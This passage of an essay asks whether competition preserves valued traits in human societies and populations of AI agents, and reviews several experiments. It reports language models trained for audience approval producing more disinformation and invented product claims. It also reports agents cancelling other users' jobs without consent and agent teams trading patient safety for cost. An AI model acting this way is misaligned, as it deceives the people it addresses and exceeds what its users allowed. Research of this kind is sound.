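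Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world as they feel about wild nature, which has good and bad sides. A few thinkers are much more hopeful. The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, for example, saw evolution as a movement towards God in which complexity, consciousness and love grow together. Locusts would still fight wars, however. Carlsmith does not share Teilhard's faith, and thinks a terrible outcome is plausible enough that people should not simply let unrestrained competition happen.

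### Why the link between fitness and value can break

These hopes depend on how closely each valued trait is linked to competitive success. Carlsmith describes a worry behind much of the writing on this subject, which is that if a powerful process pursues only one of two things that differ even slightly, they will end up far apart even if they used to go together.

Suppose three digital minds can run for 40, 80 and 120 hours a week, and each divides its time equally between work and music.

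| | Hours of work | Hours of music |
|---|---|---|
| First mind | 20 | 20 |
| Second mind | 40 | 40 |
| Third mind | 60 | 60 |
| Winner after selection for work alone | 120 | 0 |

Among the first three minds, work and music are perfectly correlated, because a mind with more time does more of both. Selecting for hard work could still eliminate music, because a variant of the third mind that gave up music could work for all 120 hours and displace the rest. The correlation came from differences in total time, and it disappears once every survivor has the maximum.

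Music would survive competition if it raised output. Suppose each hour of music makes every working hour 1 per cent more productive. A mind with 120 hours then produces the most by working for 110 and playing music for 10, which yields as much as 121 hours of work without music. Competition would reliably keep those 10 hours, but it would remove the other 50 that the third mind used to enjoy. Curiosity and friendship might survive in the same way, up to the point where more of them no longer raised output. Changes in technology could move that point.

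### The limits of evidence from the past

Bostrom doubts that we can trust evolution just because it has already produced consciousness, music and friendship. He points to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before any observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets would all look back on a steady rise from simple cells to thinking beings. They would see much the same thing if life had produced observers on nearly every planet, so they cannot tell from the record alone whether such progress was likely or lucky.

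Some philosophers would dispute this because they think our existence favours theories on which more observers exist, which would give the hopeful view some support. The bias also applies only to developments that observers need. Observers need intelligence, but people could have studied history even if no state had ever abolished slavery. The spread of humane laws is therefore better evidence about competition among societies than the rise of intelligence is about evolution in general.

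But most of that evidence comes from the last few centuries, when rapid growth and technological change may have temporarily weakened selection. Assadi suggests that practices now spread more through choice and imitation than through the success of the societies that have them. A small disadvantage might not have shown up yet. If harsh laws raised a country's annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, after two centuries it would be only 22 per cent ahead of an otherwise equal neighbour with kinder laws, and other events could easily hide the difference.

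### How rivalry has changed states

No authority stands above states, so a state that falls behind its neighbours may lose territory or disappear. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that this pressure forces states to keep increasing their productivity and military strength.

Competition can also determine which kinds of state exist. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argues that sovereign states with fixed territories had competitive advantages over other ways of organising power in Europe, such as leagues of trading towns. Sovereign rulers could make the economy more efficient, for example by standardising weights and measures, and this went along with a greater capacity to wage war, but neither advantage depended on treating people kindly.

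In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that military and economic competition between states has changed how states treat their own people. The "anarchy" in the title is the lack of any authority above states. At the 2025 workshop, MacInnes described historical cases in which new technology led to a loss of welfare, and argued that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their citizens badly.

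The same pressure can also improve people's lives. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, Prussian reformers abolished serfdom, partly because they hoped free subjects would make the state stronger. Soviet leaders in the early 1930s also feared defeat by stronger rivals, but they sought strength through rapid industrialisation. They forced peasants onto collective farms to support it, and millions starved.

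A state that needs willing soldiers and skilled workers has a selfish reason to look after them, and would lose that reason if machines could do both jobs. A RAND analysis argues that nations can fall behind because their institutions and social contract no longer suit the age, even if they keep up in technology and industry. Badly governed states may therefore lose ground to their rivals, but the institutions that suit a later age may not be humane.

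Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied to MacInnes at the workshop using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply. He argued that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare.

Invented figures can illustrate how such an equilibrium could work. Suppose two rulers care about both their people's welfare and their power over the other state. Each ruler gets 10 a year if both treat their people well, and 7 if both exploit them. If only one exploits their people, that ruler gets 12 and the other gets 5. Suppose also that if one ruler starts exploiting their people, the other responds by doing the same in every later year, as in Anna and Ben's repeated game. The ruler who starts then gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, so neither has a reason to start if the chance of another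 year is at least 40 per cent.

This requires rulers who care about welfare and can see how their rival treats its people. The rival must also have time to respond before it is conquered.

More states would make the arrangement more fragile. Suppose each government has a 2 per cent chance per year of starting to exploit its people whatever the consequences. The chance that no government does so within a decade would be 67 per cent with two states, but less than 2 per cent with 20. Mutual exploitation is also stable in this example, even with two states. Patell's argument gives a reason to think that rivalry and welfare can coexist, but not that rivalry will lead to welfare.

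### Models trained to win an audience

Researchers can study some of these pressures directly in AI systems. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes or attract attention on social media. Each model wrote competing messages about each product, candidate or news event. Another language model simulated an audience of twenty people who chose between the messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows the percentage of messages with each kind of problem before and after training in this second version.

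| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A model trained in this second way described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. American consumer law may forbid such invented details.

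The trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. Some of this success carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Falsehood and success did not always increase together in these results. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any more. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. The experiment covers only one round of training, so it cannot show whether the problems would keep growing.

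### Selection among AI agents

Retraining can change a model in ways unrelated to winning. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, separated selection from other causes of change. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another charged them 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were an altered copy of a highly profitable survivor's. In a third version, without payments, they replaced two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

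| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lines left out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37 and 94 per cent | 312 and 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37 and 10 per cent | 309 and 160 | 1.3 |
| Random replacement | 38 and 67 per cent | 310 and 383 | 6.7 |

The agents did not know about the payments and received no feedback, so they could not have planned these changes. The token market never penalised correct answers, but accuracy collapsed because working through a problem takes text, and text cost money. Some surviving instructions told agents to show no reasoning.

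Accuracy and token use remained strongly correlated in all three versions, and accuracy fell along with the tokens it depended on. The musical minds, by contrast, lost a valued trait because it stopped being correlated with success. The token market also reduced variety, and in eight of its ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

The market with fines shows that a different payment rule can protect accuracy. This supports Bostrom's proposal to change which qualities competition favors, at least for qualities that someone can measure. Checking whether an agent is kind when nobody is watching is much harder than checking a sum.

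Cooperation can evolve among such agents too. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a donor game, in which one player can give something up to help another. The two may never meet again, so giving benefits the donor only if it earns a reputation that encourages others to give to the donor later. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that these changes might come from the way each model rewrites strategies rather than from selection, since the experiment had no version without selection.

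How often language models cooperate depends on the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Over successive generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The results of an experiment on one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

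The form of competition also matters. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of agents' actions under moderate pressure to survive, but disappeared when every agent survived and the agents competed only for mates. However, the agents' behaviour came from what their language model had already learned, so it may reflect how people write about courtship more than what selection would favour.

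### Agents that share a task

Even without selection, agents that behave well alone may produce bad results together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had to try to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

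No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treated nobody else.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a different task, so more capable models do not always make worse teams.

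Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore problems outside their own assignments. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was writing down the safety requirements and giving one agent the authority to fix any part of the program.

The members of these teams had a common goal, but the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) served different users while drawing on a common resource. The study compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings.

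In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A coordinator using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams using the same model achieved 30 per cent when their members could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they could not. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

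GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs without it. Organisations that copied the teams with the best results might therefore spread a habit that many of the affected users would reject.

Good rules sometimes removed the coordinator's advantage. In a simulated clinic, teams using Opus 5 had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Clearer instructions raised their success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. This suggests that separate agents don't always do worse than a single authority, although somebody still had to write the rules and give them to every agent.

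### From short trials to the long run

These experiments can show that a mechanism works, but they are much less informative about its long-run effects. For example, if half of a very large population has a valued trait, and those with it leave slightly fewer successors in each generation than those without it, the trait might look safe in a short trial and still disappear later.

| Handicap per generation | Share with the trait after 25 generations | Generations until the share falls to 1 per cent |
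|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 7 per cent | 44 |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent | 457 |
| 0.1 per cent | 49 per cent | About 4,600 |

A trial of 25 generations would easily reveal the largest handicap but could miss the other two. Handicaps are even harder to detect in small populations, because lines can also disappear by chance. In Pilgrim and colleagues' random version, about two thirds of the founding lines disappeared without any selection.

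Some simulations run for much longer. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who choose AI assistants, give them general directions, and tend to imitate more successful users. After 2,000 generations, the population was fluctuating around a stable pattern rather than settling on one type. But the users chose among existing models and attitudes, so the simulation does not show whether selection would eventually produce minds unlike any of today's.

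Language models also start with habits learned from human writing. A short trial may show how quickly selection changes those habits, but not what would remain after selection had redesigned the minds. The researchers also set the rewards, which nobody does for rival civilisations. So neither the collapse in accuracy nor the growth of cooperation is a reliable forecast of the distant future.

### What a good test would measure

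A better test would list the valued traits before the competition starts, so that researchers don't just admire whatever survives. They should measure how much of each trait remains, since a drop from 60 hours of music to 10 is a large loss even though some music survives. They should also test groups as well as individuals, because Muir's hens became peaceful when selection acted on whole cages, and Srinivasan and colleagues' agents behaved differently in teams. Consciousness would be the hardest trait to include. Researchers could check whether minds still monitored their own thoughts, but no agreed test would show whether they felt anything.

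Researchers could next measure how much each trait hurts an agent's ability to compete. They could start with equal numbers of agents that differ only in whether they have the trait, and track which kind spreads. Repeating this with scarce and plentiful resources would show whether the trait survives only when resources are plentiful. The results would also indicate how large a subsidy of the kind Bostrom proposes would have to be.

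Researchers should decide in advance how small a handicap they want to detect, and choose the population size and number of generations accordingly. They also need a comparison group with random replacement, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used. If a trait's share levelled off above zero and stayed there as the agents became more capable, that would be much better evidence of lasting value than its survival for 25 rounds.

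Finally, researchers would have to find out whether those affected endorse the result. The survivors' approval is not enough, because competition may have changed what they want. Nobody can ask the foragers whom farmers displaced, but researchers could store copies of the first generation of agents and show them the world the last generation made. Researchers could then have the copies choose between that world and their own instead of asking for their opinion, because a language model's stated approval may only repeat what it learned in training. Researchers should also give this choice to the agents that lost, and consult any people who would have to live with the outcome.

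The first generation might reject a real improvement, so the test should let later agents explain their reasons. If the stored copies accepted the change after hearing those reasons, with their original goals intact, competition might have helped the population learn something. If the only agents who approved were those that selection had altered, the result would look like an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, and the first generation could reasonably regard it as a loss.
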